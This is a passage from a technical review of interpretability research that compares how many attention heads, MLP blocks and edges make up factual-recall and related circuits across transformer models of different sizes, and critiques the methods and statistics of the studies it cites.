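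Chughtai and colleagues illustrate this with a model that decides whether a number is divisible by 6. One part adds 1 to the score for "true" if the number is divisible by 2, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and "false" always scores 1.5. For 12, "true" scores 2 and wins by 0.5, while for 8 it scores 1 and loses by 0.5. The model answers correctly although no part of it tests for divisibility by 6.

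In Pythia-2.8B every kind of contribution was substantial, but the balance varied by relation. Among the ten heads with the largest direct effect on each prompt, 37% were subject heads, 33% relation heads and 30% mixed heads. Subject heads supplied 18% of the answer's score, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLP blocks 30%. These shares leave out several components that lowered the score. To compare relations, the researchers removed each group's direct contribution to the output and measured the loss (the model's error on the right answer). They left the group's effect on later components intact to avoid self-repair. For "plays the sport of", removing the subject heads raised the loss by 17% and removing the relation heads raised it by 254%. For "has the primary macronutrient of", the increases were 191% and 11%.

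With additive recall, the size of a circuit depends on the choice of score as well as on the ablation. A relation head that raises the logits of "Italy" and "France" equally can increase the probability of "Italy" but does not affect the difference between the two logits. Chughtai and colleagues similarly criticize the original work on the IOI circuit for explaining how GPT-2 small predicts one of two names over the other but not how it comes to predict a name at all.

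Chughtai and colleagues also found subject, relation and mixed heads in GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters), GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. One head in Pythia-6.9B took its information from the relation's tokens, like a relation head, but promoted "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham. When the researchers blocked attention from the relation's tokens to the subject, the head promoted the same sports for every player. Other heads had evidently already copied facts about the player to the relation's tokens. The researchers expect larger models to have more sophisticated circuits, but this evidence comes from one head and one type of prompt.

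### Inside the lookup

In 2023, an interpretability team at Google DeepMind tried to explain the enrichment step in terms of individual neurons, the units that make up an MLP block. They also used Pythia-2.8B, and studied its recall of whether each of 1,500 athletes played baseball, basketball or American football.

The team succeeded in locating the lookup. For an athlete with a two-token name, attention heads in the first two layers bring the first name to the surname's position. The MLP blocks of layers 2 to 6, counting from 0, then produce a vector from which a linear classifier (a weighted sum of the vector's entries) can identify the sport. The team could ablate the other components up to that point without much loss of performance.

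They could not break the five blocks down into simpler steps. The neurons that fed the classifier were already receiving input that depended on the combination of "Michael" and "Jordan", so earlier neurons had done part of the combining. This counted against the possibility that certain neurons respond only to that combination and directly signal basketball. A classifier applied to the early blocks' output became steadily more accurate through those layers on athletes it was not trained on. It should have done no better than chance if the early blocks gave each name an arbitrary code and the later ones looked up the sport for that code. Cutting the connections between the blocks damaged the lookup, so they were not simply repeating the same computation.

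The team's explanation is that the task is almost pure memorisation. A network that follows a general rule has to compute intermediate results that researchers can look for. Hardly any rule connects "Tim Duncan" with basketball and "George Brett" with baseball, so the model has to store each pair separately, and there may be no meaningful intermediate results to find. A model could still store the pairs tidily, with one neuron for each athlete, but spreading each athlete across many shared neurons uses capacity more efficiently, and training does not favour arrangements that people can read. The team also trained small networks to memorise arbitrary labels for pairs of integers, and these were no easier to interpret.

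After six to seven person-months of work, the team largely gave up on explaining the lookup. They recommended treating the early MLP blocks as one large table that assigns a vector to each name, and studying what the vector represents and how later components use it. They took the failure as evidence against trying to reverse-engineer a whole model, but did not claim to have proved that the lookup is uninterpretable. Their evidence was limited because 1,500 facts are few compared with the roughly 50,000 neurons in the five blocks, and because facts with more structure than athletes' sports may be easier to explain.

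This part of the circuit is concentrated in five MLP blocks, but its components are not interpretable. The number of blocks does not show how hard the circuit is to understand, since a larger model could store many more athletes in the same number of blocks.

### Knowledge circuits

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, counted edges. They ran ACDC on GPT-2 medium, a model with 24 layers of 16 heads, and searched for one circuit for each of 14 types of knowledge, four of which they class as factual. They used zero ablation and deleted an edge e if

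$$\log p_G(o \mid s, r) - \log p_{G \setminus e}(o \mid s, r) < \tau$$

where p_G is the probability that the current graph G gives to the right answer o for subject s and relation r, and τ is the threshold. This rule considers only the right answer, whereas the KL divergence used in other ACDC searches covers all tokens. If deleting an edge makes the right answer more likely, the left side is negative and the edge always goes.

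They tested each circuit on the facts used in the search and on other facts of the same type. Each score below is the share of prompts for which the right answer was among the ten highest-scoring tokens.

| Facts | Edges in circuit | Circuit, search facts | Full model, other facts | Circuit, other facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a country | 451 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Country of a landmark | 278 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
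| Language of a country | 329 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Native language of a person | 92 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.76 |

The full model scored 1.00 on the search facts for all four relations because Yao and colleagues had selected facts it could recall. Across the 14 types, the circuits had between 92 and 573 edges and averaged 0.73 on the search facts. Random circuits of the same size scored zero on the other facts. GPT-2 medium has 80,965 edges, counting one for each pair of connected components, so the largest circuit contains about 0.7% of them.

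Several circuits did better than the whole model on facts not used in the search. Yao and colleagues suggest that noise from other components had hurt the full model's performance. The deletion rule probably contributed, since it removes the edges that work against the right answer. The test is also lenient, because a circuit that promotes common languages in general could put "French" among the top ten without any information about France. For capitals, the full model failed on every fact not used in the search, so the test can't show whether the circuit contains the general mechanism or only the parts needed for the facts in the search.

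Yao and colleagues also looked briefly at two other models. In GPT-2 large, as in GPT-2 medium, heads and MLP blocks in many layers took part in recall, and the answer's rank among tokens rose gradually. In TinyLLaMA, a small model based on Meta's Llama design, the important components were more concentrated, and the answer's rank rose sharply over a few layers. They suspect that the models' capacity for knowledge explains the difference, but TinyLLaMA also differs from the GPT-2 models in architecture and training data.

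### One model during training

The count can change while the model's size stays the same. In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) compared 40 training snapshots of OLMo-7B, an open model with 32 layers of 32 heads, with the finished model. They used 160 facts from ten relations, including capitals, company headquarters and film directors, and kept only facts that the finished model recalled with a probability above 75%.

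Hakimi and colleagues used a method called information flow routes, which starts at the predicted token and works backwards through the computational graph, keeping the components and edges whose estimated contribution exceeds a threshold. The method avoids self-repair because it ablates nothing, and it needed little enough compute to run on every snapshot. But they report no test of whether the resulting circuits reproduce the model's answers, so the circuits' faithfulness is unknown.

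The researchers assigned a role to each head that took part in more than 10% of the relevant predictions. General heads took part in predicting tokens throughout the sentence, relation-answer heads in predicting the answers for a particular relation, and answer-specific heads in predicting the answer to a particular fact. A small remaining group took part in predicting subjects and answers.

| Heads in OLMo-7B | Early in training | Finished model |
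|---|---|---|
| General | 94 | 233 |
| Relation-answer | 8 | 78 |
| Answer-specific | 11 | 99 |
| All active heads | 113 (11%) | 423 (41%) |

All 32 MLP blocks contributed to the answers. Hakimi and colleagues caution that their method is likely to class an MLP block as general because it contains so many neurons.

The number of active heads almost quadrupled while the number of parameters stayed the same. Anyone comparing model sizes therefore has to account for how much each model was trained, or they may mistake the effect of training for the effect of scale.

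The answer-specific heads were also unstable. Of all the heads that had this role in either the last snapshot or the finished model, only about 20% had it in both. However, training continued from 838 billion tokens at the last snapshot to about 2.7 trillion in the finished model, which left plenty of time for roles to change.

The model's accuracy reached 80% on facts about places and similar categories by the fifth snapshot, but on facts about people's names only by the fourteenth. The facts about names involved more heads in layers 10 to 18. They were also much rarer, with subjects and answers that appeared about 2,000 times each on average in a large text collection, compared with 92,000 times for the other group. The extra heads could reflect this rarity or the greater difficulty of recalling a person's name.

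### Recall, reasoning and copying

A circuit for factual recall may share components with circuits for other behaviours. In *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025) tested how separable recall and reasoning are in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 28-layer model. They compared 30 recall prompts, such as "What is the capital of France?", with 30 reasoning prompts, including puzzles about rare languages that the model could not solve from memory. They classed 583 attention heads (74% of the total) as specialised, with 239 for recall, 219 for reasoning and 125 mixed.

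Disabling the heads, layers and neurons linked to recall lowered recall accuracy by 15% and reasoning accuracy by 2%. Disabling those linked to reasoning lowered reasoning accuracy by 14% and recall accuracy by 3%. Barez and colleagues' specificity measure, the targeted ability's share of the total drop, is 15 / (15 + 2), or about 0.88, for the recall components.

These results support partial separation, but they do not show that the recall circuit has 239 heads. Fartale and colleagues selected the heads by differences in their activity, and the model kept most of its recall when they disabled the whole set. If they measured accuracy on the same 30 prompts, a drop of 15% is only four or five answers. They are also inconsistent about where the components are. They say early layers serve recall and late layers serve reasoning, but their list of consistently specialised layers assigns layers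 1, 2 and 18 to reasoning and layer 25 to recall. They claim the same pattern for the Llama 3 and Mistral families, but describe experiments only on the Qwen model.

Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) question whether some heads linked to factual recall retrieve facts at all. In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, they repeated an earlier study in which the prompt contradicts something the model has learned, such as "Redefine: The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is". The model can copy "Indonesian" or recall the true answer. The earlier study had identified heads that favour the true answer and called them factual recall heads.

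Campregher and colleagues tested GPT-2 small, with 117 million parameters, and Pythia-6.9B on 10,000 prompts each. In GPT-2, they multiplied the attention that two late heads give to the false answer by ten, which raised the number of true answers from 412 to 5,274. They then replaced the false statement in each prompt with a true one and strengthened the same heads again. This should have made little difference if the heads detected falsehoods, but GPT-2 now gave the true answer less than 70% of the time. The heads seem to suppress copying whether the copied statement is true or false.

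Many of the prompts did not require recall. In 62% of the GPT-2 prompts, the subject's name contained the answer. When the heads were strengthened tenfold, GPT-2 gave the true answer to 71% of these prompts but to only 23% of the others. A recall circuit that included these heads would therefore include components that mostly help the model copy from a different part of the prompt.

Campregher and colleagues also found that each of the most influential heads in GPT-2 favoured either the true or the copied answer across all categories of facts, though with varying strength. In Pythia-6.9B, some heads mattered in one category and hardly at all in others. One favoured the copied answer for places and the true answer for languages, so its average effect was close to zero. A search that averages over all prompts could miss such a head and undercount the components in the larger model.

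The researchers say that confirming a link between specialisation and size would require testing several sizes of model from one family. They also used different prompts for each model, because they included only facts that the model could recall. The answer appeared in the subject's name in just 29% of Pythia-6.9B's prompts, so the larger model had to rely on memory more often.

### The counts side by side

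The table lists the main counts in order of model size. It leaves out causal tracing, which gives a location rather than a count, and the study of copying, which started from heads that earlier researchers had picked.

| Source | Model | Facts | What the researchers counted | Count | Evidence that the counted parts produce the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | GPT-2 medium | Four factual relations | Edges left after pruning | 92–451 | Right answer in top ten for 60–100% of search facts |
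| Geva and colleagues | GPT-2, 1.5B | 1,209 prompts | Heads whose weights map a subject to its answer | 150 of 1,200 | No test of the set alone |
| Chughtai and colleagues | Pythia-2.8B | 106 prompts | Heads with the largest direct effect on each prompt | 10, fixed in advance | Loss rises when their direct effects are removed |
| Google DeepMind team | Pythia-2.8B | Sports of 1,500 athletes | MLP blocks that look up the sport | 5 | Little loss when other early components are ablated |
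| Hakimi and colleagues | OLMo-7B | 160 facts | Heads above a contribution threshold | 423 of 1,024 | No ablation |
| Fartale and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 30 prompts | Heads more specialised for recall than for reasoning | 239 of 784 | Recall accuracy falls by 15% when they and other recall components are disabled |

The share of heads counted as taking part in recall is higher in the larger models, at 13% in GPT-2, 30% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 41% in OLMo-7B, but much of this difference comes from how those heads are defined. Geva and colleagues counted heads that store answers, whereas 233 of the 423 heads counted in OLMo-7B help to predict tokens throughout the sentence. Counting only OLMo-7B's relation-answer and answer-specific heads gives 177, or 17%, close to the GPT-2 figure. Early in training, OLMo-7B had only 113 active heads, fewer than the 150 in a GPT-2 model with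 about a fifth as many parameters.

Circuit size also depends on which facts are tested. In GPT-2 medium, the circuit for capitals has almost five times as many edges as the circuit for people's native languages. Bayat Makou and colleagues found a difference about as large between copying circuits in the smallest and largest of their five Pythia models. A comparison that used capitals in one model and native languages in another could therefore show growth or shrinkage only because the facts differed.

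The papers also use different rules to decide how many parts to count. Chughtai and colleagues chose to examine ten heads per prompt, so their number would be ten in a model of any size. Hakimi and colleagues' count depends on a 10% cut-off, and Yao and colleagues' on the threshold τ. Only Yao and colleagues measured how well the counted parts work alone, and their circuits were not equally faithful. The two rows for Pythia-2.8B show how little the numbers depend on size, since the ten heads and five MLP blocks describe different stages of recall in the same model.

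## Automated circuit searches across one model family

The effect of size is easier to isolate when one team runs the same search on several models from one family. Tigges and colleagues did this for Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They concluded that larger models have larger circuits but that the circuits carry out much the same algorithm. They did not study factual recall, so their results only suggest how a circuit for facts might change as a model grows.

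### Four tasks in Pythia

Pythia suits this comparison because its developers trained every size on the same data, about 300 billion tokens, and saved each model at 154 points during training. This makes it less likely that an effect of training, like the one in OLMo-7B, will be mistaken for an effect of size. The models still aren't equally well trained for their size, since the smallest had more than 4,000 tokens per parameter and the 2.8-billion-parameter model had about 107.

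| Task | Example prompt | Expected answer | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification (IOI) | When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary | 70 |
| Gendered pronoun | So Paul is such a good cook, isn't | he | 70 |
| Greater-than | The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17 | any number above 32 | 200 |
| Subject–verb agreement | The keys on the cabinet | are | 200 |

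The pronoun task is the closest of the four to factual recall, because the model must have learned that Paul is usually a man's name. Tigges and colleagues also describe both this task and subject–verb agreement as relying mainly on MLP blocks, which perform most of the lookup in factual recall.

For each snapshot of each model, they used EAP-IG to look for the smallest circuit that met their 80% target. They counted the components in each circuit, averaged the counts over all snapshots of a model, and correlated the averages with model size. The correlation was 0.9 for greater-than, 0.72 for both IOI and subject–verb agreement, and weakest, at 0.6, for pronouns, the task most like factual recall.

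### Testing the size claim

Tigges and colleagues do not state how many models enter each correlation. The Pythia suite has six models in the range they searched, which excludes the two largest because of the computation required. With six points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level.

| Task | Correlation | 95% confidence interval, if n = 6 | p-value, if n = 6 |
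|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | 0.90 | 0.33 to 0.99 | 0.01 |
| IOI | 0.72 | −0.22 to 0.97 | 0.11 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.72 | −0.22 to 0.97 | 0.11 |
| Gendered pronoun | 0.60 | −0.41 to 0.95 | 0.21 |

Only the correlation for the greater-than task is statistically significant, and it would narrowly fail after a standard correction for testing four tasks. All four correlations are positive, but they are not independent evidence because they come from the same six models. The largest model also strongly influences the results because it accounts for 63% of the variance in parameter count.

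A larger problem is that Tigges and colleagues did not divide the counts by the number of available components. The table below gives that number for each model, along with the number of edges if each pair of connected components has one edge.

| Model | Layers × heads | Components | Edges | 5% of edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 6 × 8 | 54 | 1,324 | 66 |
| Pythia-160m | 12 × 12 | 156 | 11,467 | 573 |
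| Pythia-410m | 24 × 16 | 408 | 80,581 | 4,029 |
| Pythia-1b | 16 × 8 | 144 | 10,009 | 500 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 24 × 16 | 408 | 80,581 | 4,029 |
| Pythia-2.8b | 32 × 32 | 1,056 | 542,257 | 27,113 |

If a circuit used the same share of the components in every model, its size would correlate at 0.90 with the number of parameters, or at 0.75 with the logarithm of that number. Using the number of parameters itself, none of the four correlations is higher than a constant share would produce. They are evidence of absolute growth at most, and the circuits' relative size could be constant or even falling.

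Comparing Pythia-1b with Pythia-410m could help show whether circuits grow with the number of parameters or with the number of components, because Pythia-1b has 2.4 times as many parameters but only about a third as many components. Tigges and colleagues plot the counts over training but do not discuss this pair. Bayat Makou and colleagues' results on copying circuits are also inconclusive. In those five models, the number of edges kept has a correlation of 0.90 with the number of components and only 0.18 with the number of parameters. But the pruning thresholds differed between models, and a common threshold could reverse that pattern.

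The smallest model also makes the trend for IOI look stronger than it is. Tigges and colleagues note that Pythia-70m has the fewest nodes in its IOI circuit and Pythia-2.8b the most. But Pythia-70m never learns the task, so a circuit with 80% of its performance reproduces very little. Its circuit also can't contain more than 54 components. Leaving out Pythia-70m would reduce the sample to five models and raise the correlation needed for significance to about 0.88.

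The search range may also have exaggerated the growth. Its initial upper limit of 5% of all edges allows 66 edges in Pythia-70m and more than 27,000 in Pythia-2.8b, or somewhat more in both if each head's query, key and value inputs count separately. The copying circuits in Pythia-70m needed about 31% of the edges, although that was a different task with a different test of faithfulness. If some searches in small models stopped at 5% without reaching the target, the circuits they found were too small. Tigges and colleagues do not say how often a search reached this initial limit.

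Averaging over all snapshots is a smaller concern. Tigges and colleagues warn that circuits from snapshots taken before a model can do the task are generally not meaningful, but the main heads for IOI appear after 2 to 8 billion tokens, so only about 11 to 14 of the 154 snapshots come too early. The counts also fluctuate later in training, sometimes a lot, with no clear pattern by model or task.

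### The same algorithm in different heads

The evidence that the algorithm recurs is more detailed than the evidence about size, but it covers only IOI. Tigges and colleagues first worked out the circuit in the fully trained Pythia-160m and found three steps. In the example with John and Mary, induction heads detect that "John" has already appeared. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) then make later heads attend less to that name. Finally, name-mover heads attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output, while copy-suppression heads lower the score of "John".

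To measure how much each step matters, they used path patching, a form of activation patching that changes what one head passes to particular later components. They compared the effect of the heads in a given role with the effect of all the heads that could influence the same step:

$$\text{share}(A \to B) = \frac{\sum_{h \in A} |e_{h \to B}|}{\sum_{h} |e_{h \to B}|}$$

Here A is the set of heads in the role, B is the next step (a later group of heads or the output), and e_{h→B} is the change when head h passes on its value from the corrupted prompt. A share of 100% would mean the heads in the role account for all of the measured effect of attention heads on that step.

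They calculated these shares for Pythia models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They used every snapshot of the smallest model after its circuit had formed, and about a third of the snapshots of the others. The name-mover and copy-suppression heads accounted for more than 70% of the direct effect on the output, and the shares for the other steps were generally above 50%. None of the shares changed dramatically during training.

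The heads in each role did change. In Pythia-160m, one head in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens of training and stopped being one after about 30 billion. The model's main successor head, which promotes the next item in a sequence and helps with the greater-than task, stopped working as one late in training, just as a head in the last layer was starting to.

The circuits differ somewhat between sizes. The one in Pythia-160m has no duplicate-token heads, which detect repeated names in the larger models. Tigges and colleagues looked for roles already found in GPT-2 small. When heads in those roles account for just over 50% of a step's effect, other heads account for almost half, so a larger model could have additional mechanisms that this test would not identify. They caution that more complex tasks may allow more varied algorithms.

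Circuit components changed less over training in larger models. Tigges and colleagues measured this by the overlap between successive sets of nodes, which is the number of nodes in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Part of the difference may be due to circuit size, since replacing one node in a 10-node circuit lowers the overlap to 82%, while replacing one in a 100-node circuit lowers it only to 98%.

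Repeated searches of a finished model show the opposite trend with size. When Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated a search with new words of similar frequency, the edges found overlapped by 79% in Pythia-70m but only 39% in Pythia-1.4b. Both results can hold because one concerns nodes during training and the other edges in a finished model. Together, they suggest that a larger model can keep using similar components even when repeated searches find different connections between them.

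### How a circuit can grow without a new algorithm

A circuit can gain heads and still implement the same algorithm, because an algorithm describes only the roles and the order in which they act. Suppose the right name leads the wrong one by 3 units in both a small and a large model, and that only name movers contribute directly to the lead. If each name mover adds 0.6 units in the small model, four of them supply 80% of the lead. If each adds 0.3 units in the large model, it takes eight to supply 80%. The share in the formula above would also stay the same, because it sums the effects of all the heads in a role, however many there are.

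Tigges and colleagues favour this explanation. They write that in larger models "more heads will take on the same roles", and that heads do not necessarily become more specialised. They infer this from the total node counts, not from a count of the heads in each role at each size. Their performance results are compatible with it, since all the models except Pythia-70m ended training with about the same scores. A wider lead in the larger models therefore probably does not explain the growth, although it may in Gao and Gao's experiments on in-context learning.

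Factual-recall circuits could grow in the same way. A larger model could have more of the subject heads and relation heads that Chughtai and colleagues described, but still recall facts by the same method. Its circuit would be less concentrated but not necessarily harder to interpret, because one description could cover many heads. Tigges and colleagues' experiments can't confirm this because none of their tasks requires a model to look up an attribute of a particular person or place.

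### Counts for factual questions up to 70 billion parameters

*Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (Uddin, Alam and Pasha, 2026) reports circuit sizes for factual questions in several models, though not all from one family. Its method, hierarchical attribution graph decomposition (HAGD), counts features instead of heads and MLP blocks. For each layer, the researchers train a transcoder, an auxiliary network that describes the layer's activity using a few active features from a large dictionary. They then use gradients to estimate how strongly each feature affects features in the next layer. The method groups closely connected features into clusters, and a separate neural network predicts which clusters belong to the circuit. Finally, the method uses ablation to remove features that have little effect.

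The table shows their results for factual questions. Preservation is the circuit's accuracy divided by the full model's. The last column is the number of nodes divided by the total number of features in all layers, where each layer's dictionary has eight features per dimension of the model's vectors.

| Model | Nodes | Edges | Preservation | Share of all features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 234 | 3,412 | 0.88 | 0.036% |
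| Llama-7B | 312 | 4,891 | 0.85 | 0.030% |
| Llama-70B | 489 | 9,234 | 0.81 | 0.009% |

If the figures are taken at face value, the circuit slightly more than doubles in absolute size while the model becomes 25 times as large, and the circuit's relative size falls by about three quarters. Uddin and colleagues also report that the circuits divide less neatly into modules as the models grow, with the modularity score falling from 0.78 to 0.69.

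The design makes these numbers hard to interpret. Only the two Llama models share a family, and the circuit in Llama-70B has 57% more nodes than the one in the smaller model. Llama-70B also has five times as many features in total, because it has more layers and wider vectors. A larger dictionary can split one broad feature into several narrow ones, so the node count could rise even if both models recalled facts in the same way. The circuits also differ in faithfulness, and all three fall short of the 0.9 that Uddin and colleagues require for sufficiency. The circuit in Llama-70B would probably need the most additional nodes to reach that level, so the 57% figure may understate the growth.

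The circuits also leave out attention heads. Recall depends on these heads, so they were presumably left active during the sufficiency test. If so, the preservation scores partly reflect components that the node counts exclude. In addition, the transcoders leave 15 to 20% of the variance in the layers' activity unexplained.

Several of the results are inconsistent with each other or with other work:

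- Uddin and colleagues measure the similarity of two circuits as the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges in either. For the factual circuits in Llama-7B and Llama-70B they report 0.74. With 4,891 and 9,234 edges, the highest possible value is 0.53. For modular arithmetic they report 0.82 for the same two models, where the edge counts allow at most 0.38. These values would be possible only if several edges in one circuit could match a single edge in the other, which their formula does not provide for.
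- The running time for Llama-70B is 28,400 seconds (7.9 hours) in one table and 28.4 hours in another. The two tables agree exactly for GPT-2 small and for models of about a billion parameters, so they appear to report the same measurement.
- They report an exhaustive search of GPT-2 small that took four hours. Even with only the model's 156 heads and MLP blocks as nodes, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible subsets, far too many to test.
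- They report that ACDC ran out of memory on Pythia-1.4B, the largest model on which Bayat Makou and colleagues ran it successfully. They also claim that existing methods fail beyond two billion parameters, although Edge Pruning had already worked on a model with 13 billion.

Uddin and colleagues do not report the full models' accuracy or the number of factual questions. They offer their code only on request, and there appears to be no independent replication. The most serious problem is the impossible similarity scores, because they involve the same edge counts as the results on size. The increase from 234 to 489 nodes is therefore not reliable evidence about how factual-recall circuits scale.

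### Other tasks and other families

The apparent evidence against growth in *Spectral Probe-Circuits* depends largely on the cut-off for counting induction heads. The paper reports a circuit of 11 heads in Pythia-410m (2.9% of the total) and 3 in Pythia-1b, counting only heads that attend to the token to be copied at least 50 times as strongly as they would if they spread their attention evenly. In a follow-up test with lower cut-offs, the full effect in Pythia-1b required between 6 and 11 heads, or 5 to 9% of the total. This removes most of the absolute decline and makes the circuit a larger share of the heads in Pythia-1b than in Pythia-410m. However, the test was a poor measure of successful copying, because the intact Pythia-1b gave the right token only 4% of the time.

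Under a looser criterion, the circuit's relative size doesn't fall as the models get larger. This criterion counts heads that attended to the token to be copied more strongly than a random-target baseline. They made up 18.1% of heads in Pythia-160m, 18.5% in Pythia-410m and 25.8% in Pythia-1b. However, strong attention to a token doesn't show that a head affects the answer.

A companion paper, *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026), covers more complex tasks, including IOI, in three models of about a billion parameters from different training pipelines. The models relied on different main attention patterns for the same task. The paper argues that if such differences persist above 70 billion parameters, a circuit found in one company's model would not carry over to another's. The recurrence of the IOI algorithm across Pythia sizes may therefore be partly due to the architecture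 and training data those models share. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out with a single family.

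## Ablation counts for factual recall in Pythia and Qwen2.5

Venkatesh provides the most direct comparison of factual-recall circuits across model sizes, using three Pythia models and three Qwen2.5 models to argue that architecture matters more than scale. The ablation counts differ greatly between the two families, but they depend on which facts the models had to recall and how much of the model each ablation removes.

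### Multi-head and grouped-query attention

Pythia uses multi-head attention, in which every head computes its own queries, keys and values. If the matrices Q_i, K_i and V_i hold these vectors for all positions in the prompt, head i computes

$$\text{head}_i = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_i K_i^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right) V_i$$

where d is again the length of a query or key vector. Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention, which Joshua Ainslie and colleagues introduced in 2023. Each head still has its own queries, but several heads share one set of keys and values, known as a key-value head. With H query heads and G key-value heads in a layer, both numbered from zero, the formula becomes

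$$\text{head}_i = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_i K_{g(i)}^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right) V_{g(i)}, \qquad g(i) = \left\lfloor \frac{iG}{H} \right\rfloor$$

Qwen2.5-1.5B has 12 query heads and 2 key-value heads per layer, so heads 0 to 5 share one set of keys and values and heads 6 to 11 share the other. Heads in a group can attend to different positions because their queries differ, but they extract the same information from any given position.

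Sharing keys and values is meant to save memory. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka explains that a model generating text stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens, so sharing them reduces how much it has to store and retrieve. Venkatesh describes any gain in interpretability as incidental.

### The results

The test used 493 facts from ten domains, including geography, chemistry, sport and mythology. The prompts were short, unfinished statements, such as "The chemical symbol for gold is", and every answer was a single token. Some answers were only the start of a name, such as "George" for "The author of 1984 is", which a model could also produce just because George is a common first name.

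Venkatesh applied zero ablation to the heads in order of importance, keeping earlier heads ablated while adding the next. If h₁ is the most important head, h₂ the next, and M the model's performance on the task, the count is

$$N_{80} = \min\{\, n : M(h_1, \dots, h_n \text{ ablated}) \le 0.2\, M(\text{intact}) \,\}$$

The count is an upper bound because ablating a smaller set of heads might impair recall as much. It also excludes the MLP blocks. A count of one means that recall depends on that head, but it doesn't show that the head contains the fact or could produce the answer alone.

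The table gives the results for facts that the models have in common.

| Model | Layers × query heads | Query heads in all | Query heads per key-value head | Ablations to destroy 80% of recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 × 12 | 144 | 1 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 × 16 | 384 | 1 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 × 32 | 1,024 | 1 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24 × 14 | 336 | 7 | 1 in the results table, 8 in the text |
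| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 × 12 | 336 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 × 28 | 784 | 7 | a single bottleneck |

Venkatesh found the same contrast between the families in indirect object identification (IOI) and induction. In IOI, the five most important heads were spread across several layers in each Pythia model but were all in one layer in each Qwen model.

For induction, Pythia-1.4B needed 22 ablations, while *Spectral Probe-Circuits* counts only 3 induction heads in Pythia-1b. Part of the difference may be because that paper separately lists 8 heads in Pythia-1b that attend almost exclusively to the previous token. Induction usually depends on such heads too, so an ablation count can include both kinds.

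Venkatesh found no induction circuit in Pythia-160M, but another team found heads there that induction depends on (*The Communication Map of a Transformer*, 2026). Mean ablation of sets of related heads removed up to 92% of the benefit the model got from repeated text, while ablating random sets of the same size removed 7%. A failed search by one method is therefore weak evidence that a small model has no circuit.

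### How the choice of facts changes the trend

Venkatesh also tested each Pythia model on all the facts it could recall. The table compares the resulting head counts with those for the shared facts and gives both as shares of the model's total heads.

| Model | Shared facts | Share of all heads | Model's own known facts | Share of all heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 135 | 94% | 135 | 94% |
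| Pythia-1.4B | 50 | 13% | 36 | 9% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 93 | 9% | 4 | 0.4% |

Between Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-6.9B, the count for shared facts rises by 86%, which fits the view that larger models spread a task over more heads. As a share of all heads, however, it falls by 30%. On each model's own facts, the count falls by 89% and the share by 96%. Whether the circuit appears to grow or shrink between these two models therefore depends on which facts are used and on whether its size is measured as a count or as a share of all heads.

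Pythia-160M contributes little to the comparison. A model that has lost 94% of its attention heads can hardly do anything, so its failure to recall facts doesn't identify a circuit. Leaving out Pythia-160M removes most of the apparent decline on shared facts.

The shared facts give a fairer test of size because both models answered the same questions, and with similar confidence. The mean logit gap, which measures the right answer's lead, was 1.20 in Pythia-1.4B and 1.10 in Pythia-6.9B. On each model's own known facts, the gaps were 1.01 and 0.65. A smaller lead is easier to eliminate, but this can't fully explain why Pythia-6.9B's count was only four on its own known facts. If every head contributed equally, a 41% smaller lead would reduce the count from 93 on the shared facts to about 55.

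The important heads also changed with the set of facts. In Pythia-6.9B, the most important one was in layer 16 for shared facts and layer 4 for the model's own facts. In Pythia-1.4B, it was in layer 23 for shared facts and layer 12 for the model's own. Venkatesh concludes that the circuit depends on the difficulty of the facts. This seriously qualifies any claim about size, since the average difficulty of the facts a model knows changes as the model grows.

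### Why larger models know rarer facts

In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) measured how recall depends on model size and topic frequency. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million published works, to the prevention of school dropout in rural areas, with 32. An automated service checked whether the references were real, and another language model judged whether they were relevant. The researchers multiplied the two scores to measure the quality of recall on a scale from 0 to 1.

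For 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, the researchers fitted the formula

$$\text{quality} = \sigma\!\left(1.48 \log_{10} P + 0.46 \log_{10} S - 5.19\right)$$

where P is the number of parameters (the constants imply that it is in billions), S is the number of published works on the topic, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Model size alone explains 42% of the variance, and topic frequency adds 18 percentage points. Under this formula, a model ten times as large could match a smaller model's quality on a topic with roughly 1,600 times fewer published works.

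Smith and colleagues base the shape of the formula on superposition, which means that retrieving one fact also picks up interference from others. If the stored vectors are nearly random, the typical overlap between two of them is about 1/√N, where N is the number of available dimensions. The model recalls a fact when its signal, which grows with the fact's frequency in training, exceeds this interference:

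$$s(f) > \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}$$

A larger model has more dimensions and therefore less interference, so weaker signals can be retrieved. The researchers present this as motivation for the formula, not proof of it.

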